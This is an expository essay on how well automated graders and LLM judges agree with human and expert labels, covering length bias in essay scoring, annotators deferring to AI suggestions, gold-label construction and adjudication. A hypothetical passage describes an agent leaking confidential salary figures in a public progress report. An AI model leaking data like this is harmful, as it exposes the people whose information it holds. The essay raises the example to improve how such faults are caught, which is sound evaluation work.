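Researchers who study automated essay scoring have argued for decades about essay length, a cue that scoring programs can share with human raters. Developers had long defended their programs by showing that the programs agreed with human raters about as well as raters agreed with each other. Attali and Burstein (2006), who worked at the Educational Testing Service, the developer of e-rater, conceded in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that this wasn't enough. A program that only measured essay length could agree with raters almost as well, they wrote, and "clearly, such a system is not valid".

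*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which the number of words and its square explained 53% of the variance in human ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.53, or about 0.73. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), Les Perelman, an MIT writing specialist and prominent critic of machine scoring, gives 0.7 as the minimum acceptable correlation between machine and human scores. A program that scored the essays in that study only by counting words would have met this standard.

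In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argued that machines matched human scores almost entirely through length. He thought length mattered so much only because the tests were artificial, with students writing quickly on a subject they had never thought about. In the data he collected, length explained 40% to 60% of the variance in scores for essays written in 25 minutes, about 20% when students had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours.

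Those figures have another possible explanation. Perelman notes that most writing assignments specify a length and that nearly all students keep to it. If all the essays are about equally long, length can't predict much of the difference in their scores, even if raters favour longer essays as much as before.

Both sides of the debate over machine essay scoring agreed that longer essays got higher scores, but they disagreed about whether this was a fault. A review by Ohio's Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018) summarises Perelman's finding that length was associated with as much as 80% of the variance in machine scores, compared with a maximum of just over 60% for human raters. It also raises the objection that a more elaborate response offers more evidence to justify a high score.

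Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They gave 84 trainee teachers a set of essays in which length was unrelated to the scores that professional raters had given. The trainees gave length less weight than the professionals did. But the experiment used the professional scores as its standard of quality, so it can't show whether the trainees gave length too little weight or the professionals gave it too much.

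It is easier to find out what a program contributes beyond length. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) compared two versions of e-rater and found that the earlier one explained little about human scores beyond what length already explained. The later version did significantly better because it relied more on topical content and vocabulary. Perelman's criticism was therefore largely right about the earlier version and less so about the later one. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) later found that a version that weighted all its features equally was just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length.

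### Mistakes that people and graders don't share

The argument is weaker where people and graders err in different ways, because their disagreements then expose the errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that graders give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and descriptive comments in code, and too little weight to defects that only matter when the code runs. In one case, the grader gave 4 out of 5 while a human expert gave 2. The comparison revealed the grader's shortcut because the expert didn't take it. An annotator who couldn't follow the code might also have given it a 4.

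People and graders can also make opposite mistakes, which lower their agreement instead of inflating it. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how annotators and GPT-4o judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. The annotators sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of the passage and marked the sentence as unsupported, while GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of the sentence and marked it as fully supported.

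The closest evidence on agent transcripts comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, of which the automated quality check caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the check passed every conversation. Many of the missed problems appear only when someone compares several turns. In one scenario, a user orders items containing dairy, then mentions a dairy allergy and asks the chatbot to confirm the order anyway.

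Zhang, Wang and Lei found that most of the problem came from the rubric and the pass/fail check, rather than from the grader's ability to follow a conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the grader scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

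The study therefore shows that human review and an automated check can reach very different verdicts on the same conversations, but it provides less evidence about how well the underlying model reads them. Its reviewers also read every turn and tool call, which many annotators don't. A grader with weaknesses of its own may also share the annotators' shortcuts, and then its disagreements with the labels reveal only its own weaknesses.

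### Labels drawn towards the grader

Agreement also rises if annotators see an AI model's answer before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers read short excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

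| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's measured performance rose by 0.32, although its answers did not change. (The F1 score in the right-hand column is for suggestions shown as plain text.) Workers accepted the suggestions at similar rates whether or not they were labeled as coming from AI.

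Workers who saw suggestions showed none of the usual signs of careless labelling: they took no less time than workers who didn't, failed test questions about as often, and reported more confidence. Agreement among annotators is not a reliable check either, because seeing the same suggestions makes their labels more alike.

The labels may still have improved. Several themes could fit an excerpt, so the suggestions may have helped workers notice themes they would otherwise have missed. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from copying. Experts might also be less willing than crowdworkers to accept suggestions.

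In the TREC comparison, annotators agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first. Thakur and colleagues had annotators label 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch, and another 4,165 pairs after seeing GPT-4o's label. The annotators' labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of the first set and 72% of the second, and the published tables imply that kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.57. The two sets covered different topics, so some of the increase may have come from easier material.

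The increase came mostly from borderline cases. Pairs that GPT-4o labeled partly supported and the annotator labeled unsupported fell from 15.1% to 8.5% of all pairs. The most serious disagreements, where GPT-4o's label was full support and the annotator's was no support, stayed at about 6%. This suggests that annotators deferred to GPT-4o on close calls but still rejected labels they thought were plainly wrong.

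Another person then relabelled 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. This person matched GPT-4o on 51% to 52% of them and the original annotator on 31% to 37%. GPT-4o's suggestions might therefore have corrected some human mistakes. But labels that annotators edit from a grader's output aren't an independent test of that grader, even if they are more accurate than unaided labels.

A different model may not provide an independent test either. On the disputed pairs that annotators had labelled from scratch, Llama 3.1's agreement with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60) was much higher than the independent person's (kappa 0.29).

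### Checks that expose a shared cue

One check is to compare transcripts that match on the suspected cue. Suppose half of a set of transcripts end with a correct answer and half with a wrong one. An annotator and a grader look only at the final answer, and each fails a random 90% of the transcripts with wrong answers and a random 10% of those with correct answers.

| Transcripts | Agreement | Kappa |
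|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 0.64 |
| Correct final answer only | 82% | 0 |
| Wrong final answer only | 82% | 0 |

The overall kappa looks respectable, but within each group the grader and the annotator agree no more than they would by chance. If both had examined the steps, they should also agree about which successful runs contained violations. Researchers can check for length in the same way by comparing runs with similar numbers of steps. They can also measure, as Chodorow and Burstein did, how much of the variation in human scores a grader's scores explain beyond what length explains. These checks work only for cues that researchers think to test. In the worked example, every transcript ends well, so grouping by outcome would change nothing.

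A useful comparison is a crude grader that uses only the cue, such as one that fails every run above a certain length or reads only the agent's closing message. If the crude grader agrees with the labels almost as well as the real grader does, as word counting did for essays, then the real grader's agreement with the labels is little evidence that it reads the steps. A large gap is more reassuring, though the real grader could still be using a cue that the crude one lacks.

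Directly changing a cue gives stronger evidence of a shortcut than sorting existing transcripts by that cue. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that adds needlessly repeated steps to a correct run and measures how often a grader prefers the longer version. Giving people the same pairs would show whether they share the preference.

Mohammadi's experiment also shows why a faulty run needs a clean counterpart. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the grader was given only the user's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. Without that comparison, researchers would have credited the grader with finding faults it could not see. The same design would work with annotators, provided that different people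 read the two versions.

When researchers know the correct answers, for instance because they planted the errors, they can also count how often people and a grader fail on the same items. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, annotators were right on 77% of the pairs they didn't call a tie, and one version of GPT-4o was right on 78% of all pairs. Leaving the ties aside, both would be wrong on about 5% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on about 22% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. A rate well above 5% would suggest a shared weakness, although it could also mean that some pairs were harder for everyone.

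To find shared mistakes without known answers, researchers have to reread some of the transcripts on which the grader and annotators agreed. The TREC recheck covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that GPT-4o and the annotators shared. In the worked example, the grader that copies the annotators' mistakes never disagrees with them, but 15 of the 95 transcripts that both passed contain a violation. A careful reader who checked 20 of those 95 at random would expect to find about three violations.

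## How experts build gold labels, and how far they agree

Researchers try to avoid shared mistakes by getting better reference labels. They call labels "gold" when they treat them as correct, usually because experts made or reviewed them. A gold label may be the majority verdict of three professionals who worked separately or one researcher's confident opinion, so the name alone gives little idea of how accurate the label is.

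### What goes into a gold label

Qualified annotators notice faults that a layperson would miss. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues accepted only people who had worked in the occupation for at least four years and had passed an interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

Training helps annotators interpret criteria the same way, but some disagreement remains. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how research papers describe their human evaluations. Three contributors spent three weeks learning to answer questions such as whether a paper gave its number of annotators. On five test papers, they matched the lead researchers' agreed answers to 81% of the yes-or-no questions, a kappa of only 0.51. These were questions of fact, but the answer could be anywhere in a long paper or its appendix.

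A written rubric defines in advance what counts as correct. For *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers judged whether each of 200 tool calls by AI agents was correct. They agreed on 95.5% of the calls, but kappa was 0.17, because the first reviewer marked no call as incorrect and the second marked eight. They disagreed about how to treat calls that weren't equivalent to the expected one, such as a safer substitute, and one more line in the instructions could have settled this.

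Time lets annotators check evidence instead of guessing, if they have access to it. The GDPval experts had the files for each task and took over an hour per comparison. Independent double labelling shows how repeatable the labels are, though it doesn't correct errors by itself. Written reasons help others work out why two labels differ. None of these projects varied experience, training and time separately, so they don't show how much each helps.

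### Three sets of expert labels

The GDPval experts saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their ranking in writing. Overall, they agreed with each other 71% of the time and with the automated grader 66% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Experts may therefore agree less as models improve, even if they take just as much care. The grader ran on GPT-5 and did worse on work by strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

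In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six researchers who study web agents labeled 1,302 runs. For each run, they judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the web environment when the screenshots weren't enough.

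Most runs had only one annotator. A second annotator labelled about 100 runs, all from one agent on one set of tasks, and the two annotators agreed on success for 89.3% of them. Experts passed about 42% of these runs. If both annotators passed runs at that rate, kappa would be about 0.78.

This figure covers only success. For side effects, the experts' labels matched only about 7% of one grader's flags. Either the grader raised many false alarms or the experts overlooked side effects, and only further labelling could show which.

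None of the twelve graders, which ran on models now well out of date, reached 70% precision on success. For each grader, experts had judged more than 30% of the runs it passed to be failures. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the grader wrote that the agent had bought it.

Experts agreed almost perfectly when grading work for *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that depend on drawings, charts and scans. Three experts independently checked one finished piece of work for each of 50 tasks, recording a pass or fail and a reason for every criterion.

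| | GDPval | AgentRewardBench | MKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the expert | Which work is better? | Did the run succeed? | Does the work meet this criterion? |
| Agreement between experts | 71% | 89.3% | 99.8% |
| Grader against experts | 66% agreement | At most 70% precision | 96.2% agreement |

GDPval and MKA both used professionals who could see the source files and didn't know which model had produced the work, so expertise doesn't explain the gap between them. A GDPval expert had to decide what matters in a legal memo, for example, and then which of two memos was better in those respects. MKA graders had criteria that gave the expected value or property, with any tolerance. For each MKA task, an expert had already spent three to eight hours assembling the files, producing a model answer and writing the criteria, and a second expert had reviewed the task, so they had made most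 of the difficult judgements before grading began. AgentRewardBench falls between the two, because annotators know the goal from the user's request but have to find the evidence in the run.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark about physical risks, similarly had two experts check predefined fields in 400 responses, such as the source of the risk and the next action. All their agreement figures were 0.97 or higher. The sample included only responses in which the model had already chosen the right kind of action, which removed one possible source of disagreement.

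The MKA experts were so consistent that almost all their disagreements with the grader were probably the grader's mistakes. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that a majority of experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that a majority passed. Some false passes came from leniency, such as giving credit for a correct figure when the work had committed to a different one.

Overall, the grader erred on 3.8% of criteria. A task has 71 criteria on average, so if errors were independent, the grader would get every verdict right on only about 6% of tasks. Its total scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts', because a few errors barely change an average over so many criteria.

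### What a checkable rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only what its author foresaw. The 99.8% shows that experts could tell whether a piece of work met the criteria, but not that the criteria covered everything important. A report could meet all of them and still contain a false statement that no criterion addressed. For example, the rubric for the chatbot that took food orders had no category for most of the faults that reviewers found.

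Two results on GDPval tasks suggest how a rubric might miss something that experts notice. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed an agent to check its files more carefully, partly by viewing the pages as images. Experts who compared whole pieces of work then preferred the agent's work 5 percentage points more often. Singh and colleagues took the image viewer away from a different agent, and its score against written criteria stayed at 88%.

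Singh and colleagues conclude that the essential information in these tasks is in text and spreadsheets. That is plausible, but the criteria may also have given little weight to layout, which experts do consider. The two experiments used different models and made different changes, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers can add a question about the work as a whole, such as whether anything else is seriously wrong with it. Experts will probably agree less on this question than on the checkable criteria, but without it they may have nowhere to record an unexpected fault.

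### Labelling small units

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people agree better about small pieces of text than about whole documents. It used 120 summaries, each about 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In the coarse condition, three annotators gave each summary a single score for how well the source supported it. In the fine condition, three annotators judged whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation between annotators' scores on a 100-point scale.

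| Summaries | One score per summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying from source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this gain is arithmetic, because averaging many small verdicts smooths out random differences. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, and annotators approve each one at random with a probability of 80%. The standard deviation of their scores would be

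√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08

or 8 points, about the same as in the fine condition, although these annotators would agree on individual clauses only by chance.

Real annotators did much better than that. In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues planted errors, such as wrong names and negations, in 50 clauses and left 50 others unchanged. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. This is better evidence for labelling by clause than the smaller spread in scores. Clause labels also show where two annotators disagree, so someone can check that passage without rereading the whole text.

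To save effort, annotators can label only some of the clauses. Using a random half of the clauses gave a similar ranking of the summaries to using the full set (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Labelling half the clauses also saves less than half the work. Most annotators thought they had to read the whole source first, and the first five clauses took a median of 116 seconds each, compared with 41 seconds over all clauses.

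Partial labelling works poorly when faults are rare. An annotator who labels a random half of a summary's clauses has an even chance of skipping the only faulty one, and three annotators with independently chosen halves would all skip it one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues warn about this, although the systems they tested made plenty of errors. Even if someone finds the faulty clause, a summary with 24 of its 25 clauses supported scores 96%, whether the error is a minor character's name or the dose of a drug.

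Labels for separate units can also miss a fault in how steps combine. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file, as its task requires, and 200 steps later posts a progress report on a public page, which it is also allowed to do. If the report includes figures from the file, the agent has leaked them. An annotator who looks at each step separately may see only a permitted file access and a harmless report. Annotators have to connect the two steps to notice the leak, so they need the full transcript and a question about the run as a whole, even if they label it step by step.

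### Experts' preferences between research proposals

Some judgements are hard to break into checkable pieces. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs did not confer, so each pair's preferences could be used to check the other's.

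Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time with members of the other pair about which of two proposals was better, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but with only 76 and 65 comparisons, that rise could be chance. Baig and colleagues recommend both the discussions and the confidence filter, but their figures support the filter more.

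The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The gold label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well other people would match these labels, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed it with that researcher. The preferred proposal got the higher score 77% of the time. A more direct measure, limited to the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

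The 77% is an estimate of how often experts share a preference when one of them sees a clear difference, so agreement would probably be lower for a random pair of proposals. More careful reading would remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions, and it attributed 17% to someone misreading the proposal. It attributed 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability.

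### Leaving out contested items

Many researchers drop items on which experts disagree. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes excluding any item with less than 60% expert agreement from its main test. Excluding these items makes the remaining labels clearer, but it also makes graders look better than they would on the full range of material.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations of about 11 turns written by professional script writers, along with alternative replies from AI models. Five annotators judged each reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The table shows how often two graders matched the most common human label.

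| Annotators who agreed | Grader answering yes or no | Grader scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

Given these shares, the yes-or-no grader matched the human label on 80% to 83% of all items. Reporting only the unanimous items would raise its score by 10 to 13 points, to 93%, without any change to the grader. Some of the difference is due to the labels, since a label that only two of five people chose is more likely to be wrong. Neither figure is the grader's true accuracy, but new conversations will also include contested cases, and the 93% doesn't measure how well the grader handles them.

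Keeping only unanimous items can also preserve the worst labels. Suppose 100 transcripts each contain a fault that any one annotator notices a third of the time, roughly the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers found planted errors. If five annotators work independently, all five will miss the fault in about 13% of the transcripts, or (2/3)⁵, and find it in about 0.4%, or (1/3)⁵. The filter would keep about 13 of the faulty transcripts, nearly all labelled as passes, and discard the 86 or so on which the annotators disagreed. A grader that found every fault would appear wrong on almost all the faulty transcripts that remained.

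Researchers may also leave out items that the grader can't handle. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks from their agreement figures, some because the grader had no internet access or couldn't run the necessary programming language. The 66% agreement figure therefore describes tasks that suited the grader. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting results for each level of human agreement, as Subasic and colleagues did, and by stating how many items they excluded and why.

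### How many annotators to use

In 2026, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget between items and annotators. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they concluded that the usual three to five annotators per item are often too few and that reliable results generally need more than ten. About 1,000 labels in total could be enough if divided well.

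The study recommended more than ten annotators per item for capturing a range of opinion, such as how many people find a comment offensive. For measuring accuracy against a majority vote, which is closer to how researchers validate a pass-or-fail grader, it favoured many items with only a few annotators each.

Other studies also reach different answers about how many ratings each item needs, depending on the purpose. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more consistent when many documents were rated once each than when half as many were rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible. The number may need to be higher if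 individual annotators have consistent habits. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number for one collection of toxic comments rose from 9 to 20.

For pass-or-fail labels, extra votes help only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 6%. But if each annotator notices a fault only a third of the time, a majority vote will catch it 26% of the time with three annotators, 21% with five, and 12% with eleven. For faults like these, investigating every transcript that anyone flags is safer than taking a vote.

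### What papers and reports disclose

Readers can judge gold labels only if researchers explain how they made them. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written text. Spurthi Tallam reports in the Hindustan Times that more than half of these papers did not state whether the annotators agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements. Only about half provided guidelines for the annotators. Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for any information at all, so even fewer probably gave enough detail to assess the labels.

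Earlier surveys also found that few papers reported agreement. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review of 135 papers, 18% of which analysed agreement. Krishna and colleagues found that, of 44 papers in which people judged long summaries, 33 used several annotators per summary but only 12 reported agreement. These surveys covered different kinds of papers, so they don't show whether reporting has improved.

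In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies while developing it. Under the standard, a report should explain how the developers created the grading criteria and checked their quality. If people did the grading, the report should describe the graders, how they worked and how far they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, the report should identify the model and any changes to it, describe the process, and state whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of people or other automated graders.

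The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can comply by disclosing that the graders agreed poorly. Its summary checklist doesn't require the share of contested items that researchers excluded, or separate counts of false passes and false fails. The checklist also allows a comparison between two automated graders, which may make the same mistakes.

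## Settling disputed labels by adjudication

When annotators disagree, a vote is the quickest way to get a single label. Adjudication takes longer because someone has to examine the evidence and reasons for each label. The choice between the two matters most when one annotator has found something in a transcript that the others missed.

### When a vote discards the right answer

Voting helps only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, as the earlier example with five annotators showed. If three annotators each mislabel 20% of transcripts independently, their majority is wrong on only about 10%. Now suppose a transcript has a fault buried in a long tool output, and each of the three has a 60% chance of missing it. The majority misses it with probability

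3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 0.65

which is worse than relying on one annotator. But all three miss it only 22% of the time (0.6³), so at least one of them finds it 78% of the time. For 43% of such faults, exactly one annotator is right and the other two outvote them.

If researchers fail every transcript that anyone flags, they also accept everyone's false alarms. If each annotator wrongly flags 10% of clean transcripts, the three together will flag 27% of them. Adjudicators can do better if they can tell real faults from false alarms. The last row of the table assumes that they review every flagged transcript, uphold 95% of the real faults and dismiss 90% of the false alarms.

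| Rule | Faults found | Clean transcripts failed |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 78% | 27% |
| Adjudication of every flag | 74% | 3% |

Those assumptions are realistic only if the annotator who found the fault can show it to others, for example by pointing to the step where the agent deleted a file. If the dispute is about whether a summary was "slightly misleading", the adjudicators have less evidence and may side with whoever argues best. The 22% of faults that all three annotators missed go undetected under all of these rules.

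### Adjudicated labels in medicine

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with adjudication on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists separately rated the severity of 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

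The consensus labels showed moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. Individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of these cases, and their majority vote had caught 88.1%. Adjudication found the other 25 cases. Finding missed disease was its main effect, but it also downgraded 10 photographs to below moderate that the majority had rated moderate or worse.

These figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy a little. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so disease that all three missed doesn't count as a miss. The same three people also produced the consensus, and one specialist's original ratings matched it much better than the others' did, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large differences more than small ones) of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80. That specialist may have been more accurate than the other two, or more persuasive in the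 discussions.

The choice of labels changed how much an AI model seemed to have improved. Krause and colleagues measured the chance that a model would give a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease a higher score than one without. Against the majority labels, this rose from 0.952 for an older model to 0.986 for a newer one. Against the adjudicated labels, it rose from 0.942 to 0.986. The majority labels had made the older model look better than it was. (The researchers had tuned the newer model on other photographs adjudicated in the same way, which may have helped it match these labels.)

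Three ophthalmologists also rated the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority rating differed from the consensus. In 36% of these cases, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a sign of disease or an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens. A colleague can point to marks like these. Adjudication also dealt with unclear criteria. The retina specialists found that the official definitions left some boundaries between ratings unclear, and many of their own early disagreements disappeared once they had agreed on more precise definitions.

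Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether a second panel would reach the same labels. Two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. Within each panel, the radiologists then discussed their disagreements through anonymous written comments. The table shows agreement between the two panels' labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for four of the six findings.

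| Finding | Majority vote | Present if anyone saw it | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A subtle fracture is easy to overlook, but the other radiologists usually accepted it once someone pointed it out. Adjudication therefore gave almost the same result as counting every fracture that anyone had seen, which takes no discussion. For fluid in the lungs, the radiologists mostly disagreed about how much was enough to count, and discussion helped where the simpler rule didn't. Discussion made agreement on nodules slightly worse, because one panel more often settled on "hedge", which the analysis treated as present.

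Duggan and colleagues could not check the panels' labels against more detailed scans, because they had none. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the two panels of radiologists each discussed the image and reached opposite conclusions.

### Specialists checking research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested adjudication on research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. These reports are closer to a long transcript than a chest X-ray is, because an X-ray fits on one screen and a report often contains hundreds of factual claims. Checking one difficult claim can take hours, because the evidence may be spread over several papers.

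The annotators were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They labelled about 40 claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradicted. The study groups the last two labels as "unsupported".

About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The experts knew that there were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which claims were tests. Of the 143 known-answer claims in the final test set, 120 contained a planted error. One error swapped the findings of two papers, and another changed one bacterial cell in 1,000 to one in 300.

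Working without help, the experts correctly judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes must have been planted errors that they accepted. They accepted these errors despite having specialist knowledge, a financial incentive and a choice of reports.

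Huang and colleagues then had the experts review the labels using a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. A grader checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons and evidence.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, the grader's reasons go to an auditor as a challenge.
3. The auditor compares the evidence for the two labels and accepts the challenge only if the grader's case is stronger.
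4. Accepted challenges change the labels, and the researchers save the result as a new version of the benchmark.
5. Only then do they score the grader, using the new labels.

The experts acted as auditors in three rounds, each with a stronger grader than the last. They did not know how good the graders were, and the instructions warned them that both the graders' verdicts and their own labels contained errors. Label accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

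The next table shows how the known-answer labels changed. Its totals match the first round, in which accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%.

| Expert's original label | Grader's verdict | Label after the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
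| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts and the grader disagreed on 63 of the 143 claims, and the experts settled 51 of those disputes correctly. They changed their label in 32 of the 40 cases where the grader was right, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong. This is good evidence that they weighed the grader's arguments instead of deferring to it. The audited labels were also more accurate than the grader's verdicts, which were right 72.7% of the time.

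In 16 cases, or 11.2%, the expert and the grader were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them because the two agreed. Independent errors would have produced about 15 such cases, so the expert and the grader don't seem to have shared a particular weakness on these claims. Stronger graders raised new disputes in later rounds, and some of the 16 must have been corrected then, because only 13 known-answer labels were still wrong at the end.

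### What the rise to 90.9% leaves open

The known-answer claims were not typical of the reports. Planted errors made up 84% of them, while 27% of the test-set claims without planted errors were unsupported. An expert who became more suspicious of every claim would label the known-answer claims more accurately but might start rejecting true claims elsewhere. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to reject claims. Natural errors may also be harder to settle than a swapped citation, which someone can check by opening two papers.

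The experts also saw the same claims repeatedly, which gave them more time and let them learn the literature. Some of the improvement might have come from a second look alone. Huang and colleagues describe no group that rechecked its labels without seeing an AI model's verdicts. The experts could see those verdicts even in a quality check a month later.

An experiment could separate these effects by dividing the experts into three groups. The first would recheck a random selection of its labels. The second would recheck labels that a grader disputed, but without seeing the grader's verdict or reasons. The third would recheck disputed labels and see both. If the second group did nearly as well as the third, the grader would be helping mainly by showing experts which labels to recheck. Hiding the verdict and reasons would also avoid the risk that AI suggestions pull labels towards the grader's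 verdict.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Many researchers use a simpler form of audit when a grader disagrees with an existing set of labels. They ask experts to review the disagreements and give the grader credit wherever the experts side with it. This can raise the grader's score but not lower it, because nobody reviews the items on which the grader agreed with the labels.

Suppose a grader agrees with the labels on 80 of 100 transcripts, but in 8 of those 80 cases both are wrong. In 12 of the 20 disagreements, the label is wrong and the grader is right. Reviewing only the disagreements raises the grader's measured accuracy from 80% to 92%, but its true accuracy is 84%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this kind of review overstates accuracy by the share of items on which the grader and the label are both wrong, if the reviewers make no mistakes.

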